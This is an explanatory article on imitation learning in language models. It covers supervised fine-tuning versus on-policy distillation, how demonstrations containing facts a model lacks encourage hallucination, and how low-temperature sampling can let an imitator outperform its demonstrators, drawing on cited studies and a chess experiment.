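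When the demonstrations came from elsewhere, however, SFT left the student well short of their source. Zhang, Gai and colleagues used the puzzle's reference solutions for Countdown, and for GSM8K they used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. SFT on these demonstrations also did more damage to unrelated abilities. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by over 2 points during the GSM8K training, compared with half a point or less when it learned from its own improved version.

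A long answer therefore isn't enough to make an imitator fall behind, but the experiment is less clear about what is. The student can represent an expert made from its own starting point, but such an expert also writes much like the student already does. An unrelated demonstrator's answers differ in style, length and how much reasoning they spell out. The comparison can't show whether a student falls behind because it is unable to copy the demonstrator or only because it has to change more to do so.

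#### A shortfall in a single step

Zhang, Gai and colleagues also prove that a poor match between student and expert can hurt even when the whole answer counts as one step, so errors can't compound. Their construction is like a maths problem with three possible answers. An expert mathematician gives a slick proof 99 times out of 100 and a plodding but correct one the other time. The student can't give the slick proof. It can give only the plodding proof or a wrong one, and it has to learn from the demonstrations which of the two is correct.

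Only one demonstration in a hundred is of any use to it. The student therefore needs about a hundred times as many as it would if the expert always wrote the plodding proof. In general, if $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best possible student would give an answer and how often the expert does, then the shortfall after $N$ demonstrations can be on the order of

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

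The expert in this example is always right, and a perfect student is possible, but the demonstrations contain little of what the student needs to see. Demonstrations that rely on facts the model doesn't know cause a related problem and also affect what the model learns to assert.

An imitator can differ from the expert without being much less accurate, though. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained on its output, using 840 answers from each to AIME questions. The two models differed by 25 to 30 percentage points on measures of answer length and of how often they used words such as "wait" and "thus", but by only about 5.5 points in accuracy. Theoretical bounds based on the distance between the two models' outputs would allow a far bigger gap in accuracy, because they count every difference in wording as if it could affect whether the answer is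 right.

### Mistakes that a perfect copy would repeat

Even a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly may be more likely to make a mistake if its answer already contains one. This effect is easy to confuse with exposure bias.

Suppose the three annotators, who answer well 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, now write answers in two parts, and each gets the two parts right independently at those same rates. A perfect copy of the mixture gets the first part right 70% of the time. If that part is right, the answer looks more like A's work, and the model gets the second part right 74% of the time. If the first part is wrong, the answer looks more like C's work, and the figure drops to 61%. Even a well-trained model shows this drop, because in this dataset a mistake is a sign that another is coming.

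Comparing an imitator with its demonstrator won't show whether the imitator does worse after its own mistakes, because the demonstrator also writes from its own earlier output. When Zhang, Gai and colleagues' students matched their experts, both may have done worse after a mistake. The way to detect the effect is to give one model two versions of the same unfinished answer, one with an error and one without, and compare what it writes next.

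Demonstrations can also teach a model to recover from mistakes, if they include examples of recovery. The expert in Super Mario Bros. never got stuck, so its recordings did not show a learner how to get unstuck. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working often includes false starts that the model then abandons. A student trained on this working learns from examples of recovery, which is a reason to expect reasoning models to cope better with their own errors. The student may still fail to recover, since it first has to detect that something is wrong.

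### On-policy distillation

The main remedy for exposure bias in language models is on-policy distillation, a method related to DAgger. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained, and "distillation" means that this model, the student, learns from another model, the teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have written each token at that point. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the cycle repeats with new answers. Because the teacher is a model rather than a person, it can grade thousands of half-finished answers, which removes DAgger's main practical difficulty.

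For a student's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to push down is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers, so it penalises the student for writing things that the teacher wouldn't. SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other direction, averaged over what the teacher writes. It therefore penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, including slick proofs that are beyond the student's ability.

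Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54, giving "54" a probability of 0.2 where the teacher gives it 0.001. That token adds 5.3 to the sum, so training strongly lowers its probability. The student then writes "so", with a probability of 0.9. Given the same wrong product, the teacher assigns "so" only 0.3, because it would probably stop to check. This adds another 1.1 and makes the student somewhat more likely to check after such an error. SFT on the teacher's answers would rarely train this behavior, because the teacher seldom writes "54" in the first place.

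On-policy feedback also deals with the three-answer maths problem. The teacher gives the plodding proof a probability of 1% and the wrong one a probability of zero. If the student gets the teacher's probabilities for both, it learns immediately that the plodding proof is better, even if the teacher's demonstrations don't include it.

#### A good teacher for this student

Zhang, Gai and colleagues warn that a teacher's grades may be unreliable on text the teacher would hardly ever write, which is the kind of text a weak student produces. So a strong model may not be a good teacher. The researchers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student under two different 7-billion-parameter teachers. One raised the student's average score on two years of AIME questions from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other raised it only to 27.1%.

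One explanation is that the probabilities a teacher assigns to answers depend partly on their quality and partly on the teacher's taste, such as a preference for short answers. Taste does no harm if the student can't act on it, or if the student's good and bad answers satisfy it equally well. It does harm when the student has to give up quality to satisfy it.

The paper illustrates this with a toy example in which an answer is a point on a plane and is correct if it lies above the horizontal axis. The teacher's answers scatter around a point two units up and two to the left, and 97.7% of them are correct. One student can shift its answers up or down but not sideways. Its closest match to the teacher is centered two units up, and it also gets 97.7% right. A second student can shift its answers only along a diagonal that rises to the right. Moving up brings it closer to the teacher's height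 but takes it equally far from the teacher's sideways position, so its closest match is centered at the origin, and only half its answers are correct. It does worse because its match to the teacher also depends on sideways position, which doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

#### What the teacher cannot supply

On-policy distillation removes the shortfall that comes from training on text the student didn't write. At best, though, the student becomes a copy of the teacher. SFT has the same limit under ideal conditions, but on-policy distillation reaches it more reliably.

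Some versions train the student only to write text that the teacher assigns high probability, without rewarding varied answers. The student then scores best by always giving the teacher's most probable answer, which can beat the teacher's average for the same reason that sampling at a low temperature can. RLHF also trains a model on its own text, but it uses a quality score instead of the teacher's probabilities.

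If the teacher has a date wrong, it gives the wrong date a high probability and the right one a low probability. A student that starts out writing the right date gets a worse score for it, and further training will teach it to stop writing that date.

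## What happens when demonstrators know things the model does not?

A true, well-written answer can still be bad to learn from, depending on what the model already knows. Suppose an annotator is asked to name the spin-off film about Han Solo and writes "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to answer such questions from what it has learned. If it didn't, training on the answer still teaches it to give a confident title when it doesn't know the answer. This kind of knowledge mismatch can also occur when an annotator writes "I don't know" about something the model has learned.

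### Where the argument comes from

The film example comes from a 2023 talk at Berkeley by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to turn that graph into answers. Demonstrations teach the model to answer correctly if their facts are in the graph, and to hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true, if those facts are missing. Schulman expected the same problem when the demonstrator is a bigger model, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more.

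The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) put it more bluntly that April in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*: "Supervised training teaches the model to lie". He credits the argument to Schulman and says that his note mostly repeats it in more words. The argument covers only questions that the model must answer from memory. If the prompt contains a text to summarise or translate, the annotator and the model have the same facts. If the model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, Goldberg sees two possible outcomes. It may memorise that one answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Developers don't know which facts a model has, so he concludes that they can't avoid such demonstrations and must use reinforcement learning.

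Leo Gao had made much the same case in 2021, in a post titled *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose the demonstrator's text $y$ depends on a fact $h$ that the model has no access to. The closest the model can come to copying the demonstrator is

$$P(y) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is how likely the model finds each possible value of $h$. Sampling from this distribution amounts to picking a value of $h$ at random and then writing as if it were known to be true. If biographers always state a year of birth flatly, and the model considers ten years equally likely for some new person, its best imitation is to state one of the ten flatly. It won't write "born around 1910", because no biographer did.

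Gao also described the reverse mismatch, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator ignores information so that its decisions match the demonstrator's. In a more specific version, an ignorant annotator's "I don't know" teaches a model to withhold a fact. The sources for Schulman and Goldberg don't quite contain this version, though people often attribute it to them. The Decoder's summary of Schulman's view attributes withholding to training with incorrect answers. Goldberg raises the problem only for models trained on GPT's output, which may learn to decline questions that they could answer but GPT couldn't.

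### A hundred questions

Suppose a demonstrator faces 100 factual questions, answers 90 correctly and declines to answer the other 10. The model knows the answers to 60 of those 90 and to none of the other 40 questions. After training, it copies the demonstrator's habit of answering nine questions in ten, so it correctly answers the 60 it knows and guesses at 30 more. If one guess in ten is correct, the guesses add 3 right answers and 27 wrong ones.

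| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Model that copies the answering habit | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Model that answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, the first model scores $63 - 27c$ and the second scores 60. Guessing raises the score only if a wrong answer loses less than a ninth of a point. Checking the demonstrations for errors wouldn't have helped, since the demonstrator made none.

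If the model also knew 4 of the answers that the demonstrator didn't, the same habit could cost it those 4 as well.

A model that can tell when it doesn't know something could learn a little more from this demonstrator. The demonstrator declined 10 of the 40 questions that the model can't answer, so the loss is lowest if the model declines these questions a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses. At temperature 1, this gives about the same totals as before. At temperature 0, the model might decline all 40, because "I don't know" has a probability of 25% and any single guess may have less. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. But a model can't learn to decline from demonstrators who never do.

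### Training on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what Google's PaLM 2-S knew before they trained it. They collected 170 answers to each factual question, using ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong. When asked where Benedict is, for instance, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

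The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but with further training they lowered it. With a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

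Across all the runs, a straight line described accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned during training, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on kinds of question absent from training. In this experiment accuracy fell as the model memorised, although Goldberg had called memorising harmless.

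Training only on the best-known facts didn't give the best accuracy either. Accuracy peaked at 40.5%, compared with 43.6% when the model trained on facts it had got right only some of the time.

That experiment tested only one model on short questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated it on three newer models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had known reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed high.

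#### Interference between facts

So the effect is real, but Kaplan and colleagues doubt that it comes from a habit of answering without knowing. If it did, any unknown fact should do about as much damage as any other. To test this, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but training on a million facts about codes lowered it by 4 at most. In runs with 10,000 facts, names that were part code lowered accuracy by an amount between the two.

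Their explanation is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In a simplified model of memory, a training step on a new place $j$ changes the score of a candidate country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the model's internal representations of the two places, $u_y$ is the output direction for country $y$, $u_{a_j}$ is the one for the new place's country, and $\bar u_j$ is the average direction of the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. Bergadena's representation is close to Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random code overlaps with almost nothing.

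*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

This is good evidence about why models forget. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before fine-tuning. In the example of the hundred questions, they would count only errors among the 60 the model knew. Schulman's argument, however, is about whether the model has learned to answer the other 40 even though it never knew the answers.

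### Questions the model never could answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this more directly. When a model can't work out the answers to a group of unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. Its best "blind guess" is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

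where $s_i$ is the training signal for question $i$ (in SFT, the demonstrated answer) and $P$ is a single distribution used for all of them. Kang and colleagues expected the model to fall back on this guess whenever a new question was beyond it.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some familiar to the model and some not. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. On new familiar questions, the model favoured the correct letter. The less familiar a question was, the closer the model's prediction came to an even split between B and C.

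They then compared three training sets of trivia questions with short answers. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question increasingly declined instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned at random, and the model trained on it was as likely to decline questions it could answer as ones it couldn't. This also supports the reverse worry, since refusals that don't match what the model doesn't know can teach it to decline questions it could have answered. An annotator's "I don't know" answers probably match the model's ignorance better than random ones do, because people and models both tend not to know obscure things.

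In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in ordinary instruction data. They split answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset, into individual claims and estimated which claims the base model Qwen3-4B already knew. From these they made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets were meant to differ only in the share of factual claims that the model already knew. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

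| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but the ones whose training answers went beyond their knowledge almost never refused. Schulman's argument predicts this result, and interference between facts doesn't obviously explain it. The harm didn't grow linearly, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' results. A half share of unknown claims did about as much harm as a full share. The test used one base model and one dataset. The training answers with fewer known claims also contained fewer claims overall, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this difference.

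### Imitators of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined such claims by training their own imitation models. They started from GPT-2 and versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations people had posted online.

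About 70 crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts with those of models trained to imitate it. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training did not improve on the base model's score, and adding data could lower it. Gudibande and colleagues show one imitator's answer, about two machine-learning algorithms, that closely follows ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but they judge it completely inaccurate.

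This fits Schulman's prediction but doesn't establish it. Gudibande and colleagues didn't measure which of ChatGPT's facts the base models already knew, and they attribute the gap mainly to the base models' weaker abilities. One of their results seems to count against the prediction. When they trained on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble Natural Questions, accuracy rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Some of those answers must have contained facts that LLaMA lacked. Gekhman and colleagues' later work suggests that these did little harm because training on the known facts taught the model to use what it already knew, and a short training run ends before a model memorises the rest.

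These were small models from 2023, trained on datasets that are small by current standards. But more data alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, and only 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on 3,468 Open Assistant examples.

### Changing the demonstrations

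The most obvious remedy is to leave facts the model doesn't know out of the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues found that filtering out these facts prevented most of the accuracy loss late in training without lowering peak accuracy, and that stopping training at the peak worked about as well. They report that Meta applied the idea to Llama 3 by keeping its instruction examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

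Long answers are harder to filter, because one answer may mix known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, handles each claim separately:

1. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the demonstration without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

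About 79% of the factual claims remained. In the biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported ones fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Nearly all the refusals were for people the ordinary model had been making things up about. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing that it was able to do.

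Letting the base model write its own demonstrations would be simpler, but it wouldn't limit them to what the model knows, because base models also make things up. When Becker and colleagues tried FLAME, an existing method of this kind, the share of supported claims in the biographies dropped slightly, to 34.0%.

Developers can instead keep the difficult questions and change the answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36 right and 22 wrong per 100 questions. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. Goldberg had thought this kind of training was hard to do because nobody knows what a model knows. Asking the model each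 question repeatedly gives a usable estimate, though generating 170 answers per question takes a lot of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues changed the training procedure instead of the demonstrations. In one method, they added a penalty for drifting from an earlier snapshot of the model, taken after one pass over known facts. The model still learned the new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell by only 2 points instead of 15. In another, they updated only the attention layers (the parts that pass information between tokens), which protected the old facts but stopped the model from learning new ones at all. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. These methods address interference, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether they make a model more willing to say that it doesn't know.

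All these remedies rely on supervised training, so Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning is too strong. Demonstrations can teach a model to decline to answer if someone first finds out what it knows.

### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning doesn't require that preliminary test, because the model tries its own answers and the rewards show which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Suppose a right answer earns $r$, a wrong one $w$ and declining $d$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays off on average when

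$$p > \frac{d - w}{r - w}$$

Kang and colleagues trained models with two versions of this scheme. In both, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3, the threshold was zero, and the models learned to guess at unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, the threshold was 60%, and they learned to decline. In the hundred-question example, guesses have only a 10% chance of being right, so a model trained with the second version should decline all 40. With the first version, it would learn to guess, which is the habit reinforcement learning was supposed to cure. Gao argued that reward encourages a model to match its confidence to its knowledge, but that holds only if a wrong answer scores lower than an honest refusal.

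In preference learning, the reward model infers $r$, $w$ and $d$ from comparisons. If judges always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, their choices settle the order of the three scores but not the distances between them. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A guess with a 10% chance of success is then worth making if declining scores 0.05, but not if it scores 0.2. According to The Decoder, Schulman raised this problem in his talk, saying that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer but gave no useful signal of how much better the preferred answer was.

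Reward models can also suffer from a knowledge mismatch. Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. In its 2023 report, Meta warned that an "information mismatch" between them could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. Experiments by Kang and colleagues make this plausible. They trained reward models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When every unfamiliar answer in the training set was correct, the reward model increasingly gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether they were true or not. When every unfamiliar answer was false, it gave them low scores. Kang and colleagues found low scores less harmful, and reward models designed to err in that direction led to more factual biographies and plot summaries.

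A reward model that starts from the same checkpoint as the chat model shares its knowledge and its gaps. It can detect when the chat model's answers contradict that knowledge. It can't check the 30 guesses in the example, but it may be able to recognise that they are guesses.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on mismatched demonstrations. They argue that pretraining produces errors wherever a model can't distinguish false statements from facts, and that the errors persist because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets the threshold for answering at zero, so a model should always guess. In the example, the model that copies the answering habit would score 63 on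 such a test and the careful one 60. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained to decline would score about 36 instead of 43, although it makes fewer than half as many errors. A developer who chooses models by their benchmark scores would therefore reject the more careful model in both cases. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to be scored differently, and don't think adding separate tests for hallucination would be enough.

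The two explanations are compatible. Becker and colleagues raised the number of refusals from 4 to 214 by changing only the training answers, so demonstrations clearly matter. Grading explains why later training might fail to correct the habit or even strengthen it. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, extends the complaint to post-training in general, saying it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of reward models that favour confident, detailed answers. If these criticisms are right, moving effort from demonstrations to preferences helps with hallucination only when the judges give enough credit for declining to answer.

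The evidence on what preference training does in practice is mixed, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated. A reader of Goldberg's note objected that the SFT models hallucinated less than the RLHF models in the InstructGPT evaluation. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. In any case, Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination in that evaluation on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, and Goldberg's argument does not cover such tasks.

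Becker and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison by testing the published versions of OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its training. After SFT, 30.7% of the claims in its biographies were supported, and it refused 9 of the 500 requests. After preference learning, 45.7% of the claims were supported and it refused 200 requests. After a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, 51.8% were supported and it refused 229. On a broader set of topics, where the model refused far less often, the share of supported claims barely changed, going from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model without preference learning, reached 47.3% on the biographies and 82.7% on the broader set. Becker and colleagues haven't tested whether combining the two approaches would do better than either alone.

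## Can a model trained only on demonstrations beat the people who wrote them?

A model can beat its demonstrators if they make different mistakes. Suppose annotators A, B and C answer well 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. A model that exactly copies an equal mix of their answers will answer well 70% of the time. Suppose also that every prompt has one good answer, and that the model assigns it a probability of 70%. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model will always give the good answer and score 100%, ten points more than A.

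### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The mixture reflects how often the demonstrators give each answer, and sampling at a temperature near 0 picks the most common one. Mistakes that differ from person to person get few votes each, so this sampling removes them, an effect called denoising.

The good answer can win with 30% of the probability if the other 70% is spread over several wrong answers that each have less. It can win even when every demonstrator is usually wrong. Suppose two demonstrators each give the good answer 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one always gives wrong answer A and the other always gives wrong answer B. If each voted for their most frequent answer, the good answer would get no votes. But in an equal mixture of the two, the good answer has 40% of the probability and each wrong answer has 30%, so at temperature 0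 the model always gives the good answer on this prompt.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature lifts the model above its best demonstrator exactly when temperature 0 would. They give two cases where this happens. One is a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks scatter, so the model keeps the knowledge and drops the slips, and no crowd is necessary. The other is a group of specialists who are always right in their own field and guess everywhere else. With three specialists and four possible answers to each prompt, an exact copy gives the right answer a probability of

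$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = 50\%$$

and each wrong answer about 17%. On a test that covers the three fields equally, each specialist also scores 50%. The model at temperature 0 scores 100%.

### Mistakes that demonstrators share

Voting fails when demonstrators tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts touch on a popular misconception and that most of the annotators' errors on those prompts are identical. The annotators' overall scores can stay exactly as they were:

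| | Prompts with a misconception (20%) | Other prompts (80%) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 82.5% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Exact copy, temperature 1 | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Exact copy, temperature 0 | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Lowering the temperature now helps on four out of five prompts and hurts on the rest, where the model repeats the misconception every time. The model scores 80%, which beats the average annotator but not A.

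If $s$ is the share of prompts on which the likeliest answer is wrong, a model at temperature 0 scores $1 - s$. It beats a best demonstrator who scores $a$ only if

$$s < 1 - a$$

With A at 90%, misconceptions can affect less than a tenth of the prompts. A demonstrator who was right 99% of the time would leave almost no room for improvement. So voting should help most when the demonstrators are mediocre and independent.

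Hiring more annotators with the same misconception wouldn't change the result, but assigning the work differently could. If A wrote more than two-thirds of the answers to the misconception prompts and B and C shared the rest, the good answer would have over half the probability on those prompts, and the model would score 100% again.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, which they called ChessFormers, to play chess by imitation. Their data came from about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and were trained with the ordinary next-token loss.

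The researchers rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, which put the 1000 model roughly 500 points above the best player in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

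To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games by the 1000-rated model and compared its choices at different temperatures. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but most of the gain came from a small number of positions, where it could exceed 5 points. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every move except one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model converges on the move that saves Black.

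This fits the idea of a vote. Weak players often play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, but they don't all blunder in the same position or in the same way.

#### Why the strongest dataset gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They write that a 1000-rated player may be like a "noisy" 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. Weaker players know much of what somewhat stronger players know but apply it unreliably. To play above a 1500 rating, a model would need knowledge that few players in the dataset have, and voting can't supply it.

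To test this explanation, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. As the explanation predicts, moves varied most in the dataset of players rated up to 1000, less in the one up to 1300 and least in the one up to 1500. But three datasets are weak evidence of a trend, and the measurement covers only positions with over 100 recorded moves, which are mainly openings and endings. A simpler explanation is that 1500 may be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board, since two of the models finished near 1500 and the third failed to get past it. Training a larger model on the same dataset of players rated up to 1500 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

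After about move 15, nearly every chess position is new, so the vote can't be a literal count of earlier moves in that exact position, which is what the theory suggests. The model must instead pool evidence from positions that it represents as similar. Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations and found that the representations grouped positions by who was winning, among other things. Most prompts to a language model are also new, so voting in language also depends on how well the model generalises.

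The same researchers tested pretrained language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models scored better at lower temperatures. But these questions have short answers that can be chosen by vote, and the researchers didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

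In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues distinguish denoising from two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They tested all three on invented facts, with simulated experts writing the training data.

| Route | What the data need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts write about the same things and make different mistakes | 100 experts, each right about 20% of facts: over 80% accuracy at temperature 0, near 20% at temperature 1 |
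| Selection | Experts write more about what they know | Near-perfect accuracy with enough experts, each right about only 1% or 10% of facts |
| Generalisation | Facts from different experts combine in a way the model can learn | 34% on questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple guessing |

Denoising worked even though the experts were wrong 80% of the time, because their errors were random. For any fact, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 spread their answers across other people, places or occupations. If there were 40 plausible wrong answers, each would get about two votes. With only five experts, the right answer would get one vote on average, no more than some of the wrong ones. A model with many demonstrators can therefore do far better than any of them, but only if their errors are as independent as they were in this simulation.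 Abreu and colleagues point out that in reality people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

Selection, as in the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer, is their answer to that problem. To simulate it, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different level of accuracy in each cluster. An expert with accuracy $s$ in a cluster wrote about a fact in it with probability

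$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

so $\alpha$ controls how closely experts stick to what they know. Take an expert who is right 90% of the time in one cluster and 1% of the time elsewhere. When $\alpha$ is 1, this expert writes down 90% of the facts in the first cluster that come up and 1% of the others. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, the figures are 92% and about 21%. The expert then writes a lot of nonsense about other subjects, and with 5,000 clusters there are many more outsiders than specialists on any subject. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.8. It rose with the number of experts, because a larger group covers more of the clusters well. The researchers decoded greedily unless they stated otherwise, so these scores probably reflect some voting as well as selection.

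Generalisation is the only route that gives answers no demonstrator could have given. Abreu and colleagues tested it with the two-fact questions, and they explain the model's partial success by simplicity. Memorising a handful of two-fact examples is simpler than learning a rule for combining facts, but as the number of examples grows, learning the rule becomes simpler than memorising them all. Consistent with this, accuracy on questions that joined facts from different experts rose steadily as they added examples. Their early tests suggested that a bigger model would help little.

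The model scored much higher, over 60%, when it wrote out the intermediate step, but for a different reason. Writing out the step splits a question that none of the experts could answer into two that individual experts could. Once the model has named the country where a person was born, it needs only one fact about that country, which one of the experts knows. Reasoning models routinely write out such steps, so they may be able to exceed their demonstrators on problems that divide into familiar parts. The experiment doesn't cover discoveries that go beyond any combination of the experts' facts, and the researchers say that their framework leaves these out.

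### What pretraining contributes

In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the model learns only from its demonstrators. That is true of a ChessFormer, which starts with random parameters, but a language model has already learned from many other people's writing in pretraining before it sees any demonstrations. By Lambert's figures, the demonstrations for Tülu 3 would be less than a ten-thousandth of the size of a typical pretraining dataset.

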